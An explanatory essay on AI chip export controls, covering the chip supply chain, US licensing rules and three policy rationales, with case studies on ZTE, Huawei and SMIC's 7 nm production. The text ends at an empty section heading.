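# Choke points, compute governance and market access: three rationales for AI chip export policy

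## AI chips, their supply chain and export law

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train and run AI models. A few companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, supply these chips and the software, machines and memory needed to produce them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export to China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Later rules also covered memory, more countries and, in November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules.

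Officials, researchers and chip companies argue about the rules on three different grounds.

The choke-point rationale is that a government should keep a rival behind by denying it the few inputs that the rival cannot soon replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies this rationale to chipmaking equipment, with controls meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

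Compute governance uses control over chips and data centres to observe, allocate or limit AI development, whoever the developer is. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power, or compute, suits this purpose because chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, while people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models.

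Proponents of market access argue that selling chips widely serves the seller's country better than withholding them, because foreign buyers then build on its technology and its companies earn money to develop the next generation. Some of this reasoning appears even in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announces a new restriction but also commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

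### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand. Nvidia's engineers write code that describes what each part of the chip should do, and design software turns it into a layout that a factory can print. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the market for this software, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong's *EDA Market Primer* (2026).

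Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, make up much of the remainder. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each, and expected Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

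The factory that makes the chip from the layout depends on other companies' machines. These build the chip in layers on a thin silicon disc. One machine deposits a film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third etches away the unwanted material, and a fourth inspects the result. These steps repeat for each layer. The printing step, called lithography, largely determines how small the transistors can be. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres or more, and needs several passes to print comparable detail.

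ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it as the largest chip equipment maker overall that year, with revenue of $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American, which matters a good deal for the reach of US law.

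Nvidia sends the H100 design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These percentages include chips for phones, cars and appliances as well as AI chips, so SMIC's near-tie with Samsung doesn't show how many AI chips SMIC can make.

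The H100 is so fast that it would sit idle waiting for data from ordinary memory, so it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of memory chips stacked vertically, with enough connections to deliver data at the speed AI work needs. Three companies make nearly all of it: Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) gives Counterpoint Research figures of 50% for SK hynix and 18% for Micron. (The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding.) SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, so shares can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same.

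Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H100's processor, also packages the chip. Packaging capacity and memory supply have both had trouble keeping up with demand, according to S&P Global data cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A country that can make processors may therefore still lack the packaging or memory it needs to produce enough finished AI chips.

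A server usually holds eight H100s, and a network joins servers into a cluster that can work on one task. Each chip costs about $25,000 and draws 700 watts, according to Epoch AI's data, so 100,000 of them would cost about $2.5 billion and draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Few buyers can afford that. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its records do not cover every chip owner.

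### Training and inference

Those clusters train and run AI models. In training, the computer repeatedly processes data from a large body of it, compares the model's output with what it should have been, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of compute depends on how many weights the model has, how much data it processes and how many times it goes through the same data. As a rough example, suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, a round number for a very large model. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and might sustain 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to finish the run, and a cluster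 of 30,000 would need a little over three months.

Producing a single answer with a finished model, known as inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. But a popular service runs many copies of its model all day, and the total can become very large. Inference also strains different parts of the hardware than training does. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word, so the speed of the memory often matters more than the speed of the processor.

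The same H100 can do either job, and an exporter cannot tell from the chip which one the buyer intends. Developers also mix the two. After the main training run, they refine the model with further methods, some of which have it generate many answers and then adjust its weights according to how good those answers were.

### How a US export control works

The legal basis for US export controls on AI chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also lets BIS keep a list of foreign parties and uses that threaten US security or foreign policy. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

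BIS gives each type of controlled good a classification number and a technical description. AI chips above certain limits fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. An exporter finds the number whose description matches the product, then checks whether goods with that number need a licence for the destination country. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. China, including Hong Kong, is in the group under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

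Needing a licence is different from being unable to get one. How BIS will judge an application depends on a review policy, which it publishes in advance. The October 2023 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) contains all three of the usual policies:

- Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. This applied to AI chips bound for China.
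- Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. This applied to other countries that the rule covered, such as the United Arab Emirates, but not to a buyer there with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China.
- Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application without leaning either way. This applied to certain less sensitive items.

BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled items. It did this in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review.

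The Entity List restricts exports to companies by name. When BIS adds a company, exporters need a licence to sell it the items specified in its entry. For many companies, the entry covers everything under US export law, including ordinary parts that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. But a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

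TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so US export controls would have limited reach if they covered only goods from the United States. Several foreign direct product rules extend the controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or tools. Each rule has two conditions. The first concerns how the product was made, for example in a factory that uses certain American machines. The second concerns its destination, which can be a country, a company on the Entity List or a particular use. A foreign seller needs a US licence only if the sale meets both conditions.

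Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the limits and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC would need a licence from BIS, even though no American company is a party to the order and nothing crosses the US border. Using design software from Synopsys or Cadence, or etching machines from Lam Research, would be enough to meet the first part, and delivery to China meets the second. Because American firms are so prominent in design software and chipmaking equipment, it is hard to make an advanced chip anywhere without meeting the first part.

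In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the same method to chipmaking equipment. Its new rules can cover a foreign company's equipment merely because it contains a chip that required American technology to produce.

Some controls depend on what the buyer does with the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the newest of them. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

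BIS issues most of these measures as interim final rules, which bind companies immediately or within weeks, with public comment afterwards. Companies have complained that this leaves them no time to prepare. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips fall under 3A090, BIS needs a number that an exporter can work out from a data sheet. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

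TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

TPP multiplies speed by bit length because speed alone would be misleading. The same H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate, but each operation handles half as many digits. Its TPP is then 1,979 × 8, again about 15,800, so a company gains nothing by quoting its chip's speed in a different number format.

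TPP measures only the processor. It leaves out memory speed and how well the chip works with others in a cluster, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently in use. BIS can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre to set a limit for a site instead of a chip, as it does in the November 2026 rule.

### The main rules, 2018 to November 2026

- 13 August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
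- May 2019: BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs.
- December 2020: BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS controls AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the chip limits, extends them to more countries and controls more equipment.
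- 2 December 2024: BIS controls HBM and further equipment, with new foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review, as ABC News reported.
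- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect, adds licence requirements for five countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, in Morrison Foerster's summary.

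## Choosing a choke point

The choke-point rationale starts from Farrell and Newman's (2019) argument in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global business gathers at a few hubs, and that a government that controls a hub can use it against other countries. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread economic power around, because so many firms in so many countries would trade with one another.

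Hubs form without anyone planning them because newcomers gain most by joining the network that others already use, and big operators have lower costs per customer and learn more from their work. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. By then, a bank without access to SWIFT had no comparable way to do international business.

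A government can use a hub in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and it can deny a rival access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub, and if the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to agree. Both also require laws and agencies that can compel the companies concerned. The United States had laws to obtain data from the big internet companies but none to make them cut another country off, so it could not use the chokepoint effect on the internet.

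Chips fit this theory imperfectly. SWIFT is hard to replace because a competitor would have to persuade thousands of banks to switch together, although a determined government can order its own banks onto a different network. ASML is the only company that can build EUV machines, and a government cannot create that ability by decree.

### The argument and its tests

Applied to AI, the argument for denial has four premises:

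1. A rival needs a particular input to build powerful AI, and inferior versions are a poor substitute.
2. The few companies that supply it answer to one government, or to several that will act together.
3. The rival cannot make or smuggle enough of it during the years that matter.
4. The delay is worth more than the lost sales and the effort at replacement that denial provokes.

The fourth premise is a strategic judgement, and people who agree on every fact about chips may still disagree on it. The other premises depend on the input, and a government can check them with five questions.

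- How few companies supply it? A buyer refused by one of twenty suppliers goes to the next.
- Under whose law are they? An American rule may reach a Dutch or Korean company through the foreign direct product rules, but the company's own government may resist.
- How long would the rival need to replace it? The answer depends on whether the rival lacks the technology or has just never bothered. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts chipmaking machines with rare-earth metals. China has over 80% of the world's capacity to refine these metals, but other countries know how to do it and would rush to build refineries if China stopped selling.
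- How specific is it to AI? Denying an input that also goes into phones and cars harms many buyers who have nothing to do with AI, and costs the seller more.
- How easy is it to police? Size, price and the need for repairs all matter here.

AI chips do well on the first two questions. Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official, estimated in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that Nvidia accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China that year. The chips are also specific to AI. But they are small and light and can work for years without servicing by the manufacturer, which makes them attractive to smugglers.

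China could already design advanced AI chips. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Allen (2025) notes in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip, the first Ascend 910, in mid-2019, while Nvidia's first 7 nm AI chip went on sale in 2020. Huawei designed its chip, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactured it. Nvidia's more durable advantage was CUDA, the programming software on which its customers had built their own code.

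The three companies that dominate chip design software have most of their staff in the United States. But software is easy to copy, and a Chinese company can pirate an old version or keep using one it bought before the ban. The United States can still forbid foundries abroad from making the resulting chip, but that stops working once a factory in China can make it. Engineers also use the software to design every kind of advanced chip, not only AI chips.

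Lithography has even fewer suppliers. Besides EUV machines, the ones that matter are immersion DUV machines, which project light through a film of water and are used to make chips between about 45 and 7 nm. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell immersion DUV machines, as Khan noted in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to turn EUV into a commercial product, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. One EUV machine now costs nearly $400 million and fills a room, and ASML's engineers usually help install it.

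That makes a lithography machine hard to hide. Ordering one under another name is easier, so an inspector may know where a machine is and still be wrong about who uses it. Khan wrote in 2021 that there was no precedent for diverting chipmaking equipment inside China. IAPS has since described how Huawei used networks of affiliated companies to get immersion DUV machines that it could not have bought itself.

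Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean, so controlling it requires South Korea's cooperation or a rule that applies to factories there. HBM is nearly as specific to AI as the chips it is used with, and nearly as portable, although only a company that can package it with a processor has much use for it. Making a substitute requires advanced memory-chip manufacturing equipment. The United States restricted that equipment in October 2022 but did not control HBM itself until December 2024, which gave Chinese buyers two years to stock up.

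The last candidate is the components inside the chipmaking machines. An EUV machine depends on light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers from the United States and Germany. Allen considers American components the most durable US advantage in chips, because a company without them would have to repeat about seventy years of industrial development. But a valve or a sensor is much easier to ship unnoticed than a whole machine, and may have many innocent uses. Denying components also acts slowly, because the machine it stops would not have made a chip until several years later.

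| Input | Suppliers | Governments that matter most | Time to replace | Specific to AI | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia far ahead | United States, Taiwan | Short for design, long for manufacture | Yes | Hard |
| Design software | Three with over 85% | United States | Long, but old copies still work | No | Hard, except at foreign foundries |
| Lithography | One for EUV, two for immersion DUV | Netherlands, Japan | Over a decade for EUV | No | Easy to locate, harder to know the user |
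| HBM | Three | South Korea, United States | Depends on access to memory-making machines | Mostly | Hard |
| Machine components | Varies by part | United States, Germany, Japan | Longest, in Allen's view | No | Hard for small parts |

No input passes every test. The inputs most specific to AI are also the easiest to carry across a border. The machines that would take longest to replace are used across the whole chip industry and come largely from other countries, so a government that wants a lasting effect has to accept some harm to ordinary chip production and persuade its allies to join in.

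The allies need the legal authority to impose controls as well as the will. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, distinguish controls on listed goods, named users, particular uses, and services such as repairing a machine already sold. They find gaps between the American and allied regimes. A choke point is only partial if a government can block the export of a machine but can't stop engineers from servicing it.

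### Machines before chips

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed the case for restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Khan, who cited Farrell and Newman's article, called lithography the primary choke point in China's supply chain and named deposition, etching and process control as secondary ones. Six companies, all American, Dutch or Japanese, had 78% of the equipment market. Khan expected that without their advanced machines, Chinese factories would eventually decline to making 90 nm chips at best, when leading AI chips already required 16 nm or smaller. He thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade.

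Economics seemed to favour controlling chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies able to make chips at 180 nm or below, but only three that could make 5 nm chips or planned to. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, so the world could support very few, and whoever controlled the equipment could largely decide which countries had these factories. Khan and Flynn also expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because the world would need the same number of chips and other buyers would need the equipment to make them.

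Khan and Flynn wanted to keep selling chips to China, whereas the later rules restricted those sales. They wanted China to depend on democracies for its advanced chips, so that those countries could refuse to supply the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while supplying everybody else. Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) added that the order of the controls matters. If a government bans chip sales but still allows sales of the machines that make chips, Chinese buyers' money will go to Chinese factories and create the domestic industry that the ban was supposed to prevent.

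In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) compared equipment bans starting at different chip sizes. Denying China all the machines for making chips of 45 nm and below would leave it with chips about 25 times as costly to use as 5 nm ones. The cost penalty would be 13-fold for a ban starting at 28 nm, fivefold at 16 nm, and less than twofold at 5 nm. The broadest ban would do the most damage, but it would also put the most sales at risk, a projected $9.6 billion in 2021 compared with $1.1 billion at 16 nm, and would cover machines that China was closer to making for itself. Khan thought a limit of 28 or 16 nm would be easier to sustain.

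Khan also compared a ban on lithography machines alone with a ban on every type of machine that China could not make. Banning lithography alone is simple, since a factory without it has no use for its other machines, but China could then put all its money into one problem. The broader ban would force China to solve many hard problems at once, and would show the Dutch and the Japanese that American companies were giving up sales too. Khan argued that either control should be imposed only if all the producing countries take part and China cannot make the item itself.

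Governments have never tried the whole programme. The rules that IAPS describes still allowed exports of older immersion machines to China, so SMIC's later production of 7 nm chips is not a fair test of Khan's forecast of a decline to 90 nm.

### Xeon, ZTE and Huawei

The United States had tried denial on a smaller scale in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling Xeon processors, then standard in supercomputers, to several Chinese centres with military ties. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, bought the processors through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers with them, according to Allen's 2022 CSIS report.

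Flynn describes a different failure, from 2016. The builders of another supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, could not get Xeons, so they used a Chinese processor instead. TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world for two years, and money that would have gone to Intel went to China's own processor industry. Flynn adds that the Chinese processor may have been made in a factory with American equipment, which the United States still allowed China to buy.

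So the Xeon ban failed both because it was hard to enforce and because the chips could be replaced. Allen's version of the argument supports banning sales to a whole country, since a seller cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones. Flynn's version supports restricting chipmaking machines first.

Denial worked far better against ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $1.2 billion, but the US government then caught it breaking the settlement and cut it off from American chips in April 2018. International telecommunications standards specified many of those chips, so ZTE had nothing to replace them with. Its production stopped, and within months the previously profitable company was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi Jinping's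 personal request.

The punishment devastated one company and showed every other Chinese company what the United States could do. In July 2018 a newspaper of China's science ministry began publishing a list of 35 technologies in which foreigners controlled choke points for China, seven of them in semiconductors. The national chip fund, which had started with $21 billion in 2014, received another $35 billion in 2019. Chinese firms stockpiled so many chips and machines that suppliers called these purchases "non-market demand".

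Huawei was a harder target because it designed its own chips. Its 2019 Entity List entry applied mainly to exports from the United States, so TSMC could keep making Huawei's designs in Taiwan. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) calls the approach clumsy because even American chip companies often have their products made abroad. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's designs in 2020, Huawei lost TSMC as the supplier of both its phone processors and its Ascend AI chips.

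The Huawei case is the best early evidence for the choke-point rationale because it separates design from manufacture. Huawei's engineers knew as much about chip design after the rule as before, yet the company couldn't meet demand. The case is weaker evidence about how long denial lasts, since Allen himself calls the break with TSMC temporary, and CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* argues that Beijing would never let so important a company collapse.

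### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Until 2022, official US policy was to let China advance while staying about two generations ahead, which meant relaxing the limits every few years as the technology moved on. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ended that policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He described the old "sliding scale" and said that the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because these technologies underlie so many others.

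Sullivan also said that export controls imposed that year had pushed Russia into using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that such controls could hurt an adversary as well as prevent harm.

With a fixed lead as the goal, officials can stop adding restrictions once China is two generations behind. Seeking the largest possible lead gives them no stopping point, and each new Chinese product becomes a reason for another restriction. This goal also leaves out the argument's fourth premise, that the delay should be worth what the United States gives up for it, since the country could always give up more to gain a slightly longer lead. Sullivan did not say how much it should give up.

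### The four layers of October 2022

Three weeks later BIS published the rules that put the new aim into practice. Part of the policy was already public, because Nvidia and AMD had disclosed at the start of September that they now needed licences to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. Critics had said the licence requirement would help Chinese chip designers.

Allen agrees that a ban on chips alone would have helped Chinese chip designers. Before the ban, they could not match Nvidia's performance and so had few customers. Without customers, they could not spread their costs over many chips or get programmers to write software for those chips, and so they stayed behind. A ban on Nvidia's chips alone would have given them those customers. Chinese data centres would have had a few bad years, and then the Chinese designers would have caught up.

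The October rules added three more layers to address this, each meant to close a gap left by the one before. A Chinese buyer that cannot get Nvidia's chips will turn to a Chinese designer. The second layer therefore restricts American design software and, more importantly, uses the foreign direct product rule to keep foundries abroad from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. BIS had already used this approach against Huawei and now applied it to all of China.

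The designer could then pirate software and have SMIC make its chips. So the third layer restricts the machines that a Chinese factory needs to make advanced memory chips or processors at 16 nm or below. For factories already at that level, it also blocks older machines and help from American engineers. SMIC had only just reached mass production at 14 nm, eight years after Intel, and BIS was trying to shut down that production line.

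SMIC might still buy from Chinese toolmakers, so the fourth layer cuts off those toolmakers' access to American components. A Chinese company that wants an advanced AI chip then needs a domestic version of nearly everything, because even a good Chinese etching machine is not much help without a lithography machine.

Allen's account explains why the layers belong together and implies that a weakness in any one of them weakens the whole policy. Two weaknesses were visible at the time. Only the United States had adopted the rules, although the Netherlands and Japan supplied the lithography machines. Both countries announced their own controls in March 2023. BIS was also slow. It had not put Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, on the Entity List in time, while a Chinese buyer could set up a new shell company in days. Meanwhile, Chinese factories had been buying much more equipment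 than they immediately needed.

### The will to replace and the ability

The most common objection to denial is that it is self-defeating. Chinese companies used to buy foreign chips and machines because they were better. Now that the United States could cut them off at any time, they have a reason to buy Chinese products even when those are worse. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours wider sales, makes the same case in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025).

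ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) criticizes the ban on chips but accepts that chipmaking equipment is a true choke point. Others criticize equipment controls too. According to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), Chinese factories have begun designing production lines without American tools because they no longer trust American toolmakers as suppliers.

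Allen's answer has two parts. The first is that China was already determined to replace foreign chip technology. It set targets for doing so in 2015, and after ZTE these became a matter of national security. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work full time on removing American technology. A US official told CSIS that China's determination "was already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten even before October 2022.

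This is good evidence that the October 2022 controls didn't create the will to replace American technology, but it doesn't show that export controls never do. YMTC was afraid because of what had happened to ZTE, so American denial had already created that will in 2018. A government that plans to cut off a country for the first time cannot argue that the will to replace its technology already exists.

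Second, a country may want to replace a technology but be unable to. Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis, which found that China was likely to beat its official targets in chip design and manufacturing but miss them in equipment and materials. Allen thinks the difficulty of each technology predicts progress better than the strictness of the controls does. Money cannot close the gap quickly either. By 2023, a US official thought China's chip subsidies had exceeded what the industry could use well.

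Allen's argument about chips complicates his case here. He accepts that banning Nvidia alone would have helped Chinese designers by giving them customers, who bring the scale and experience a company needs to improve. The same must hold for Chinese toolmakers when factories stop buying American machines. YMTC's campaign, for example, included several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Over time, the will to replace American machines does produce the ability to do so, and how quickly depends on how much the local product still has to improve. A Chinese etching machine that is nearly good enough may need only a few loyal customers, while a Chinese EUV machine needs years of physics and engineering work first, even with loyal customers.

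Allen suggests that China would have kept developing its own chips even if the United States had kept selling. If the United States sold China nuclear submarines, he argues, China would buy them, take them apart and go on building its own, so the sales would not create lasting dependence. The comparison fits the Chinese state better than it fits Chinese companies. In 2019 Beijing ordered government agencies and many state-owned firms to remove foreign technology within three years, yet in 2022 Nvidia still had nearly the whole Chinese market for AI chips, because most buyers chose the better product when left to themselves.

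The objection is therefore strongest for AI chips, because China already had capable designers who needed customers. It is weakest for EUV lithography, because China had no EUV machine of its own to sell to its chipmakers. Khan's 2021 condition, to control only what China cannot make, leads to about the same distinction. Under that condition, what should be controlled changes whenever a Chinese supplier succeeds, and a control that was sensible when BIS wrote it may later do little except protect that supplier from foreign competition.

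## Whether a choke point lasts: substitutes, allies and retaliation

A choke point fails if the rival finds a substitute, if an ally keeps supplying what the United States withholds, or if the rival retaliates painfully enough that Washington lifts the control. Analysts can look for a substitute by checking how small Chinese factories can make a chip's features, how many chips they produce and how many of those work. Dutch and Japanese sales and repair contracts can show whether allies are still supplying China. Retaliation has worked if BIS suspends a rule even though China has become no better at making chips.

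### Finer chips from older machines

In late August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights took one apart and found a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. BIS had written the October 2022 rules to keep Chinese factories from reaching that level, but TechInsights had already found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining computer in July 2022. The quantity was new, since Huawei needed millions of processors for the phone.

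SMIC did this without EUV machines. TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips without them, in 2018, so engineers knew that it was possible. The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that depends on the factory's skill. For an immersion DUV machine with a good k of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm. An EUV machine reaches about 13 nm. The "7 nm" in a chip's name is only a label, and the finest wiring in such a chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm. The DUV machine's half-pitch is therefore about twice what a 7 nm chip needs and nearly three times what a 5 nm chip needs.

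A factory can make up the difference by repeating the process. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the silicon disc, coats the disc again and prints the lines in between. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its proper place. To avoid some of the risk of misalignment, the factory can instead print a coarse line, deposit a film on both its sides and remove the line, which leaves two finer lines. Doing this twice gives four. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. A layer that an EUV machine prints in one pass may need three or four exposures this way, with extra deposition and etching, so the same factory produces fewer discs a month.

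The extra steps also leave more defects, and defects hurt large chips most. In the simplest model, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A successful phone is poor evidence that a foundry can make AI chips in quantity, because larger chips are more likely to contain a fatal defect. Suppose a factory leaves 0.15 fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 86%, and an AI chip of 6 square centimetres has a yield of 41%. If repeated exposure doubles the defects to 0.30, the phone processor's yield falls to a tolerable 74%, but the AI chip's falls to 17%. About 90 chips of that size fit on a standard disc, so the factory would get 15 good ones instead of 37. Real yields can be better, because designers can rescue some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts.

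The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip at the time, had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. That yield is low by TSMC's standards, but the increase doubled the number of working chips from the same machines. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's newest phones on a process called N+3, developed from its 7 nm technology. TechInsights judged the process much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, and expected serious yield problems because SMIC still relied on repeated DUV exposure.

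The lack of EUV machines slowed SMIC but did not prevent it from making 7 nm chips. Without EUV, each finer generation of chips needs more exposures, which increases SMIC's disadvantage as competitors with EUV machines move on to 3 nm and 2 nm.

### How many Ascend chips, and with whose memory

Figures for Huawei's output differ because some count finished chips and others count dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 figure, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range. Each 910C combines two dies, so comparing Huawei's die count with Nvidia's count of finished chips makes Huawei's output look twice as large as it is.

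Part of this output came from Taiwan. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million Ascend dies for companies secretly buying for Huawei, despite the foreign direct product rule. Huawei could package these dies for years afterwards. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what SMIC could make, and a falling stock of TSMC dies could hide progress at SMIC.

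High-bandwidth memory was the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it, and Huawei had been using stacks that Chinese companies bought from Samsung before the export control of December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 of the 910C, less than half of what Huawei planned. Huawei announced the same month that its next Ascend chips would use memory of its own design, but manufacturing that memory still requires machines to drill fine vertical channels through the memory chips and bond the chips in stacks.

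The memory shortage helps explain why Somala and Bye put Huawei so far behind Nvidia in total compute. It also complicates Nvidia's claim that bans help Huawei. A ban on Nvidia's chips may well send Huawei more customers, but without more memory Huawei may not be able to make enough chips to serve them.

### Chinese machines

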